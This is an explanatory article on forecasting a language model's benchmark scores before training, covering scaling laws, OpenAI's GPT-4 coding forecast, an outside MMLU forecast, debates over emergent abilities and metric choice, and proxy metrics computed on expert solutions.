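# Forecasting a language model's downstream task performance before it is trained

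## What is predicted, and from what

Forecasting downstream performance means estimating, before training a large language model, how well it will do at tasks people want done, such as answering exam questions or writing working code. The forecaster measures smaller or older models, fits a curve through their results and extends the curve to the size of the planned model. The planned training run is called the *target run*, and the cheaper runs that supply points for the curve are called *proxy runs*.

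The reasons for wanting the answer early are mostly practical. A developer can usually afford only one run at the largest size, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues observed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a projection that the computing for pretraining alone will cost over $1 billion for some models by 2027. Someone has to approve that budget, and someone has to pick one recipe (the data, architecture and training settings) out of many that nobody can try at full size. Safety teams have their own reason: they want to know at what scale a dangerous ability will appear, so that safeguards are ready before the model is. OpenAI gave a similar reason for trying to predict GPT-4's abilities, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) recall in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models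 with Scale Remained Elusive?*

### Pretraining, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters*. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. During *pretraining*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token throughout a huge body of text, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

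*Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. It is the average, over all predicted tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. For a single token, a probability of 100% gives a loss of 0 nats, 50% gives 0.69 nats and 10% gives 2.30 nats.

Pretraining yields a *base model* with general knowledge. In *post-training*, developers then fine-tune the model on curated examples, often of instructions with good answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that a grader approves or that pass an automatic check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability come increasingly from this stage, including from techniques that let a model use more computing while it answers. Most forecasting methods extrapolate pretraining, so a forecast that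 is accurate for a base model can still be wrong about the product that a developer releases.

Researchers normally forecast a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking them. MMLU has exam-like questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. Random guessing gets 25%, the *chance level*, so a score of 26% is little evidence of ability. Hoffmann and colleagues list scores of 34.5% for the average human rater and 89.8% for experts. Chance is close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the model has to produce the number itself.

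### Compute

*Compute* is the arithmetic that training uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A simple product approximates it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues get the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as part of the work of relating tokens to each other over a long text, but it is accurate enough for planning.

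A target run with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, for example, uses 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. A proxy run with a thousandth of the compute, about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, could have 220 million parameters and 64 billion tokens. The parameter and token counts both shrink by a factor of roughly 32, so both models get about 290 tokens per parameter. If this is the largest proxy run, the *extrapolation factor* is 1,000.

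The calculation also has legal weight in the European Union. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models Becoming Applicable in August*, a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, reports that developers should estimate training compute before pretraining starts, and that the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. The example run is about 120 times smaller than that threshold. However, compute alone does not determine what a model can do. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would also take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP but would produce a different model.

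### The loss laws

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links compute, model size or data to loss or to a task score. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, model size and data, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Their law for model size, when data is plentiful, is L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95. This improvement is slow, but its regularity makes extrapolation tempting.

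Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and popularised a form that treats size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss an ideal model would still have, since no model can predict natural text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The forecaster fits all five constants (E, A, B, a and b) to the proxy runs, then plugs in the target model's N and D.

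With constants in hand the example becomes concrete. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research organisation Epoch AI, re-fitted the formula to data recovered from Hoffmann's plots and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Applied to the two runs above, the formula gives:

| Run | E | Size term | Data term | Loss (nats) |
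|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters, 64 billion tokens | 1.817 | 0.605 | 0.232 | 2.654 |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.817 | 0.182 | 0.066 | 2.065 |

Using a thousand times more compute lowers the loss by 0.59 nats, which raises the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token from about 7% to about 13%. The exact values hold only for Hoffmann's text and tokeniser, and 2 trillion tokens is beyond the fitted data, which stop at 500 billion.

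The history of these two laws shows how much the fitting matters. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised scaling both equally, by about 3.2 times each. Part of the difference came from the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller towards the end. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for every model, which overstated the loss of shorter runs and tilted the result towards bigger models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that also attributes the difference to poor tuning and the way parameters were counted, choices that distort small models most. Besiroglu and colleagues later found that Hoffmann's constants were off because the fitting program had stopped too early and the paper had rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28.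 The rounding alone was enough to inflate the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter under the faulty fit and about 20 under the re-fit.

That figure of 20 is easy to misuse. It minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but many developers train small models, including the 7-billion-parameter example, on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

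Careful work can forecast loss very accurately. The Marin community, which releases its models openly, published an advance forecast for the largest run of its Delphi suite, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOP. The forecast was based on runs with about 300 times less compute, and the final loss came within 0.2% of it, according to the model card, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. Simply fitting Hoffmann's formula to small runs does not guarantee this accuracy. *Meta Models* (2026) tested several methods on seven larger Delphi runs and found that a plain fit of the formula to the small runs missed by 0.149 nats on average, while Marin's forecast missed by 0.018.

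### Why task scores are less regular

Loss is averaged over a very large number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million for testing, whereas a benchmark may have a few hundred or a few thousand questions. Unlike accuracy, loss also reflects every small change in probability. If a small model gives 20% to the right option and 40% to a wrong one, and a larger model gives them 35% and 38%, the loss on the right option drops from 1.61 to 1.05. That is a large improvement, but both models still get the question wrong. A small further shift toward the right option would then raise the score on that question from 0 to 1.

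Schaeffer and colleagues measured this loss of information across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, they calculated the correlation between score and compute for each question. When the score was the log-probability of the right answer, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they measured that probability relative to the listed wrong options, only 40% did, and converting to right-or-wrong marks lowered the correlations again. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. The models are small and old by now, but the loss results from how the score is calculated, so it applies to any multiple-choice test marked this way.

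Small models get almost no problems with free-form answers right, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report that the Delphi models stayed at the noise floor on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP, and that the 10²³ FLOP model solved 25.9%. Researchers call this pattern *emergence*.

A given loss also does not guarantee a given score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which scores level off or worsen with scale. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, but also a result that loss and capability correspond as long as the pretraining data stays the same. If that holds, loss is a reasonable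 intermediate step for predicting a target model's scores from proxy runs trained on the same data, but a much less reliable one for predicting across models from different developers.

### Four questions that people confuse

In one kind of forecast, the forecaster uses a planned model's size, data and training recipe to predict its score, preferably with an error estimate. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and came within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

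A developer choosing between two recipes needs to predict only which will do better. A method that underestimates both by ten points still ranks them correctly. The comparison fails when the recipe that wins in small models loses in large ones. Lourie and colleagues compared positions for the normalisation layers, the parts of a network that keep its internal numbers in a stable range, and found that placing them before the main operations works better as models grow. A comparison at one tiny size could have favoured a different position.

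The probability that a model's score will pass a threshold depends on the size of the forecast error as much as on the central estimate. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a test, and the forecast for its next model is 46%. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the chance of reaching 50% is about 16%. With a standard deviation of 12 points, it is about 37%, and the company should probably prepare differently even though the central estimate is the same.

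**What will the best model in the world score by some date?** Proxy runs cannot answer this, because the answer depends on what other developers spend and discover. Hoffmann and colleagues report that in 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test its scaling law, scored 67.6% by March 2022. It used the same compute as the team's earlier model Gopher, which scored 60.0%, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times as many tokens. A forecast based on compute alone would have missed that gain. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, works on this question for AI agents. One of its methods uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and then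 uses that rating to predict the benchmark score.

### The evidence and the order of the job

A developer's own proxy runs provide the cleanest evidence, because the developer can keep the training recipe fixed and change only the scale. These runs cost money, but they can be much cheaper than training the target model. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same architecture and data as their two target models. This took less than 1% of the compute needed to train both targets.

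Outsiders can rarely train their own models for this purpose, so they use models that others have published. The training is already paid for and there are many models to test, but their training recipes differ in ways that nobody fully documents. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) works with this variation by estimating a score near the top of what post-trained models reach at a given pretraining budget, rather than the typical score.

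Forecasters can also extrapolate from small models fine-tuned on the task itself. Extra training on similar problems can bring out an ability that a small model would otherwise not show, which gives the forecaster a score above zero to extrapolate. But the forecast is for a model without this fine-tuning, so the forecaster also needs a reason to think the results carry over. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that training on the target task can make performance *appear* more predictable.

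The steps are much the same with any of these. The forecaster first chooses a score that changes measurably in the models at hand, then trains or collects those models. If the small models cannot do the task at all, the forecaster needs a way to measure partial ability before fitting anything. Bhagia and colleagues fit two curves, one from N and D to *task loss*, which is the loss on the benchmark's correct answers alone, and the other from task loss to accuracy. The forecaster then runs a *backtest*, fitting the method to older or smaller models and checking it against later or larger ones whose scores are already known. After the backtest, the forecaster can judge whether the error is small enough for the decision that prompted the forecast.

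## How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of a language model's task performance for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions, one of the model's final loss on a body of computer code and one of how often it would write working programs on part of a test called HumanEval.

OpenAI attempted both forecasts to check that its training software behaved the same way at every scale, as it was meant to. The team needed such software because a run as large as GPT-4's can't be tuned by trial and error. A final loss well above the forecast would have suggested a fault in the run. OpenAI described GPT-4 in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, as its first large model whose training performance it could predict accurately in advance. It had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier to test the system, and had found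 and fixed some bugs.

### The loss forecast

OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4 and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, like Hoffmann's E. The exponent b is negative, so aC^b shrinks as compute grows. The proxy runs each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the extrapolation factor is at least 10,000.

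The formula has three constants, rather than the five in Hoffmann's, because it does not separate model size from data. That simplification works if the developer always divides compute between parameters and tokens by the same rule. For example, if both grow with the square root of compute, the size term in the re-fitted version of Hoffmann's formula falls as C^−0.174 and the data term as C^−0.183. These exponents are close enough that a single power law can replace the two terms. The simplification would fail if the target run had a very different ratio of tokens to parameters from the proxy runs.

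OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from it. Partial results would have made the prediction easier, because the loss halfway through a run already shows roughly what the final loss will be.

The test text was OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data. The codebase is large, so the measured loss has little random noise. OpenAI plots the loss in bits per word against compute, starting at about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute. The proxy runs therefore cover roughly six orders of magnitude, and the forecast extends the curve by four more. OpenAI calls the prediction highly accurate but doesn't report the error, so readers can't compare it with Marin's 0.2% error over a much shorter extrapolation.

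### The coding forecast

HumanEval consists of 164 problems that ask for a Python function, and automatic tests decide whether each function works. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that pass. OpenAI did not extrapolate the pass rate itself. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems and fitted a power law to the result:

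−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The constants α and k are positive. The left side is zero if the model solves every problem on every attempt, and it grows as the model fails more often. OpenAI measures compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so C equals 1 for GPT-4 and α is the forecast for the left side.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proxy run with 1/100,000 of GPT-4's compute has a value of 4.0 on the left side, using natural logarithms, and that a run with 1/1,000 has a value of 2.0. A hundredfold increase in compute halved the value, so another thousandfold increase should divide it by 2.83, giving 0.71 for the target run. Converted to typical (geometric mean) pass rates, the two proxy runs are at 1.8% and 13.5%, and the forecast for the target run is 49%. If a modest measurement error had raised the larger proxy run's value from 2.0 to 2.2, the forecast would have been 41%, eight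 points lower.

OpenAI's proxy runs used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The compute axis of OpenAI's plot starts at about a millionth of GPT-4's compute, so on a logarithmic scale the forecast extends the curve about as far beyond the proxy runs as the runs themselves span. This makes it more fragile than the loss forecast.

If a model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. One such problem would make the whole group's average infinite, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. Because of this filter, adding a smaller proxy run extends the fitted curve to smaller models but removes every problem that the smaller model never solves. Allowing more attempts per problem can keep some of the hard ones in the set, but it takes more compute.

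The filter also limits the forecast's usefulness for predicting new abilities. OpenAI hypothesised that the power law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but the method can only test this on problems that small models sometimes solve.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. Grouping makes the trend steadier, because the pass rate on a single problem occasionally falls as models scale up. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. The company mentions no public registry, and outsiders learned of the predictions and the results from the same document.

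The published plot covers only the third easiest bucket, which contains 23 problems. OpenAI describes the predictions for this bucket as very accurate and reports that those for the other five were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI does not explain that miss, but the form of the formula could be part of the reason. The loss formula includes a constant c for the errors that remain at any scale. The coding formula has no such constant, so it predicts that pass rates will approach 100% as compute grows. If a few attempts always fail for reasons that scale does not fix, such as an ambiguous instruction, pass rates should fall short of the forecast most visibly on the easiest problems, where the forecast is already close to 100%.

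### Why a mean log pass rate is not a pass rate

OpenAI forecast the mean log pass rate, which doesn't determine the share of problems a model will solve, even for the 23 problems in the plot. That share is what most people want to know from a coding test. A model with a pass rate of 0.9 on one problem and 0.1 on another has an average pass rate of 0.5. The mean of the two natural logarithms is −1.20, which converts back to 0.3, the geometric mean. A model with a pass rate of 0.3 on both problems has the same mean log pass rate, but its average pass rate is only 0.3.

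A forecaster who converts the average logarithm back into a pass rate gets the geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average and so gives only a lower limit on it. With two problems and a geometric mean of 0.3, for example, the average pass rate can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.545. Sorting problems by difficulty narrows this range because pass rates within a bucket are more alike, but they may spread out again in a model a thousand times larger than the ones OpenAI used for the sorting.

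Averaging logarithms also gives more weight to improvements on problems the model rarely solves. If a larger model's pass rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1 on a hard problem and stays at 0.9 on another, the average rises only from 0.455 to 0.5, but the geometric mean roughly triples, from about 0.095 to 0.3. This sensitivity to early progress makes the measure useful for extrapolation, though a user who needs working code would notice a much smaller difference.

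GPT-4's ordinary score on HumanEval was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's overall score. Even perfect predictions for all six buckets would have left it uncertain, because the 15 excluded problems could change it by up to nine points.

### What OpenAI left out

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the calculation. The company withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety, and the plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It also did not publish the fitted constants, error bars or number of attempts per problem. It gave no data points for the five buckets without a plot, so readers do not know by how much the prediction for the easiest bucket missed.

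OpenAI also does not list the other tasks, if any, on which it tried the method. An accurate forecast on one benchmark is much weaker evidence if the developer tried ten and published the one with the smoothest curve than if it picked that benchmark in advance. OpenAI did acknowledge that some abilities remain hard to predict, citing Hindsight Neglect, a task on which GPT-4 reversed a downward trend.

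OpenAI predicted performance on a group of coding problems across a thousandfold increase in compute, using a fixed training method and a score that was already measurable in small models. This is still good evidence that such predictions can work under those conditions, but it is little evidence that developers can predict benchmark scores in general.

### An outsider's forecast of the MMLU score

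*GPT-4 Predictions*, a February 2023 post by an outside forecaster, tried to predict GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU, a commonly quoted score. The forecaster had no proxy runs and did not know how large GPT-4 was, so the first step was to guess the training compute. A range of 2,000 to 15,000 GPUs running for one to six months gave a median of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The forecaster then assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and used Hoffmann's original formula to calculate a loss of 1.873.

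The last step was a straight line from loss to MMLU score. The post lists five earlier models, and fitting a line to them gives the values in the right-hand column:

| Model | Loss from the formula | Actual MMLU score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
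| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 (forecast) | 1.873 | 86.4% | 78.9% |

The forecaster's own review, *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, gives the prediction as 79.4%, rather than the 78.9% in the table. GPT-4 scored at least seven points higher than either figure.

How accurate the forecast was depends on the measure. The forecaster calculated an error of 8.1% relative to the true score and considered the prediction fairly accurate. A commenter objected that near the top of the scale one should compare error rates instead. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the 13.6% it actually got wrong.

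A miss of this size was not unusual. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports that an S-shaped curve predicts overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute with an average error of six points. The results in the table from before GPT-4 also gave reason to doubt the line's accuracy. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, but their scores differ by 16 points, and the line misses GPT-3's score by nearly nine.

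The guess about compute may have caused more of the forecast's error than the straight line did. The retrospective cites a later estimate of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, roughly four times the original guess. Doubling both the assumed parameters and the assumed tokens, which quadruples the compute, lowers the predicted loss to 1.838, and the same line then gives about 86%. This near-perfect match with GPT-4's actual score is probably partly luck, because the line fits GPT-3 poorly. The line must also fail at lower losses, since it reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77 and the formula allows losses down to 1.69.

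OpenAI knew its own compute and had its own proxy runs, so it avoided the largest source of error in the outside forecast. But it published no MMLU prediction, so we can't tell how much better it would have done on the same question.

### Whether OpenAI has published such predictions since

In 2023 OpenAI planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped that other developers would do the same. These predictions would have covered more capabilities than the GPT-4 exercise and been made earlier. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable set of predictions since.

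OpenAI did make forecasting part of its internal safety procedures. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to forecasting how catastrophic risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare safeguards, and assigned the work to a team that reports to an internal advisory group. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), forecasts can trigger tests of a model that is still in development, and models that OpenAI expects to reach the highest risk level need extra safeguards before they are finished. The same document lists what the company will publish for major releases, which includes test results and the reasons for its decisions but not forecasts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also relies on evaluating models before deployment.

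In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities. It based this on expert assessments and on evaluations from "the past few days". On September 1, it confirmed the level in *Path to Astra*, after further tests in which the model found and exploited unknown security flaws. The evidence OpenAI presented came from testing Astra itself. OpenAI may also have made forecasts from smaller models, but it published none that outsiders could compare with the result.

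## Choosing a score that can be extrapolated

A *metric* is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. The same outputs can show a clear trend under one metric and none under another, so a forecaster who picks the wrong metric may have no trend to extrapolate, however many proxy runs they do. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results from the mean log pass rate, which already changed measurably in its small models.

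### Emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Most later work uses this definition. On a plot of score against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold scale, then rises well above chance. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted this rise.

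One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores jumped at 2 × 10²² FLOP, with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did not jump until 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Extending a straight line through the two smaller models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have given about 32% for the largest.

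A flat line can also mislead people about why a model fails. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, a later model with much the same design, trained with about eight times the compute, beat chance.

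### How a metric can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the metric, not the model. If the loss per token falls smoothly with scale, the probability of getting a token right rises smoothly too. But many tests give a point only if the whole answer matches exactly. If an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the exact-match score is pⁿ.

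With ten tokens, per-token accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give exact-match scores of 0.11, 0.35 and 0.60. A wider range shows the whole curve:

| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the top two rows, the model makes almost a third fewer errors, but its exact-match score barely changes. The paper acknowledges that real models' errors are not independent, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published jumps. It also helps explain why OpenAI's logarithm worked, since −log(pⁿ) is n times the per-token loss, which is smooth.

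Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a true exact-match score of 0.001 has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, the same score as a model with no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra test problems for two arithmetic tasks and found that all four GPT-3 models they could query, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, scored above chance. When they re-scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with scale instead of jumping.

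The evidence for other model families came from results on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the jumps that an annotator had labelled as emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and the usual multiple-choice mark, which is 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so the jumps could have appeared under others. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

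The researchers also created a jump on purpose. They trained small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images with an error below a cutoff, an "ability" appeared suddenly. These results don't rule out real jumps, and the paper claims only that *some* reported ones are artefacts.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some researchers replying question whether the smoother metric measures the right thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but its edit distance from the correct answer is only one token. They also object that the extra-data result is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. I think that's a fair complaint about the plot, but a forecaster can still use a trend on a logarithmic axis.

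Other replies cite evidence from particular tasks. Wei and colleagues had already noted that jumps occur on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue, but those tasks are usually scored all-or-nothing too. French-to-English translation also improved suddenly under BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference and so seems to give partial credit. However, in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU itself fell sharply after small increases in the error rate, so the metric could still explain the sudden improvement.

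Better evidence comes from tests with continuous probabilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) re-scored partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Performance still improved suddenly when measured by the probability of the correct answer or by the Brier score, and the improvement began once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models with a continuous score. The rise in performance became smooth on a Persian question-answering task but stayed sharp on MMLU and an arithmetic task.

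Chance in training may explain some jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that the scores of small networks differing only in their random starting point fall into two clusters, even under a continuous metric based on the highest loss on any token of the correct answer. According to Berti and colleagues, the experiment used 200 to 250 networks at each size, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A developer who trains one model per size could therefore see a jump even though the probability of success had risen only gradually. On a task like this, the appropriate forecast for a single target run is a probability of success. Nobody has repeated pretraining hundreds of times at the scale of a commercial model, so it is unclear how often chance produces such jumps at that scale.

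Berti and colleagues also describe an analysis of thousands of models from a public leaderboard that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But those models came from many developers, and if performance jumps at a different size in each model family, the average improvement will look gradual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

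Even when the metric explains the jump, the jump can still be hard to forecast. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

### From log-likelihood to a multiple-choice mark

On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to favour one of a few listed options rather than get a long answer exactly right, but its scores are still hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from the model's raw output to its final score to find where the link with compute weakens.

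The calculation starts with the *log-likelihood* of the right option, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it out of everything it could write next. Exponentiating gives the probability and leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The test program then divides that probability by the total for all the listed options to get the right option's share. The model gets the mark if this share is larger than any other option's.

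An invented question with four options shows what can happen as models grow:

| Model | Probability of right option | Probabilities of wrong options | Log-likelihood | Share of right option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.010, 0.005, 0.005 | −3.91 | 50% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.060, 0.010, 0.010 | −3.22 | 33% | 0 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.040, 0.040, 0.040 | −2.53 | 40% | 1 |

The log-likelihood rises by the same amount each time, but the share falls and then partly recovers, and the answer is marked right, then wrong, then right again. On ARC Challenge, the division was the first step to weaken the link with compute.

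Wrong options typically gain probability too as compute increases, presumably because larger models are better at recognising plausible answers. But among questions with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by many orders of magnitude.

Averaging over a benchmark does not remove the problem. Suppose the right option has 40% of the probability on every question. The model gets every question right if the three wrong options split the remaining 60% evenly, but gets every question wrong if one of them has all of it. The average wrong option has 20% in both cases. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

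Switching to the Brier score barely helps, because it is calculated from the same shares. It correlated with compute about as weakly as the right option's share did, and only accuracy correlated more weakly. The Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but a curve without jumps can still be a poor basis for predicting the next model's score.

### Scores computed on expert solutions

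Hard reasoning problems need a different kind of score because small models rarely reach the answer. Patel, Reddy and colleagues propose one in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give the model a problem together with an expert's written solution and record the model's predictions at each token. A model that cannot solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial steps when given the preceding ones. The expert can be a person or a stronger model. The method takes little compute because the model under test doesn't have to write anything.

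At each token, they compute ten statistics, including the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, whether that token is among the top five, and how spread out the predictions are. They then average each statistic over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. This produces 80 *proxy metrics*.

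The weighting can change the result considerably. Suppose a model's top prediction matches the expert on the first and third of three tokens, and the tokens' weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The plain average is 0.67, but the weighted average is (0.1 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.40, because the model missed the token with the largest weight.

Two of Patel and colleagues' three experiments concern ranking. In one, they ranked 18 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relationship. Loss on general web text reached 0.36, the best single proxy metric 0.54 and a learned combination of all 80 metrics 0.81. They fitted the combination on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every split. Fitting the combination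 still required real scores for some of the models on the four benchmarks, and all the models ranked had already finished training.

The other ranking experiment is closer to a decision that developers face before a large run. Researchers trained small models of 4 to 90 million parameters on each of 25 candidate datasets, then used them to predict which datasets would produce the best models at 1 billion parameters. The best proxy metric ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking the datasets by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute to match that accuracy. The researchers chose the proxy metric from the 80 after seeing the results, which probably makes it look somewhat better than it is.

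Patel and colleagues forecast a score only in the remaining experiment. They used saved versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, from its first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points when they predicted from proxy metrics, 5.9 from loss and 5.5 from compute.

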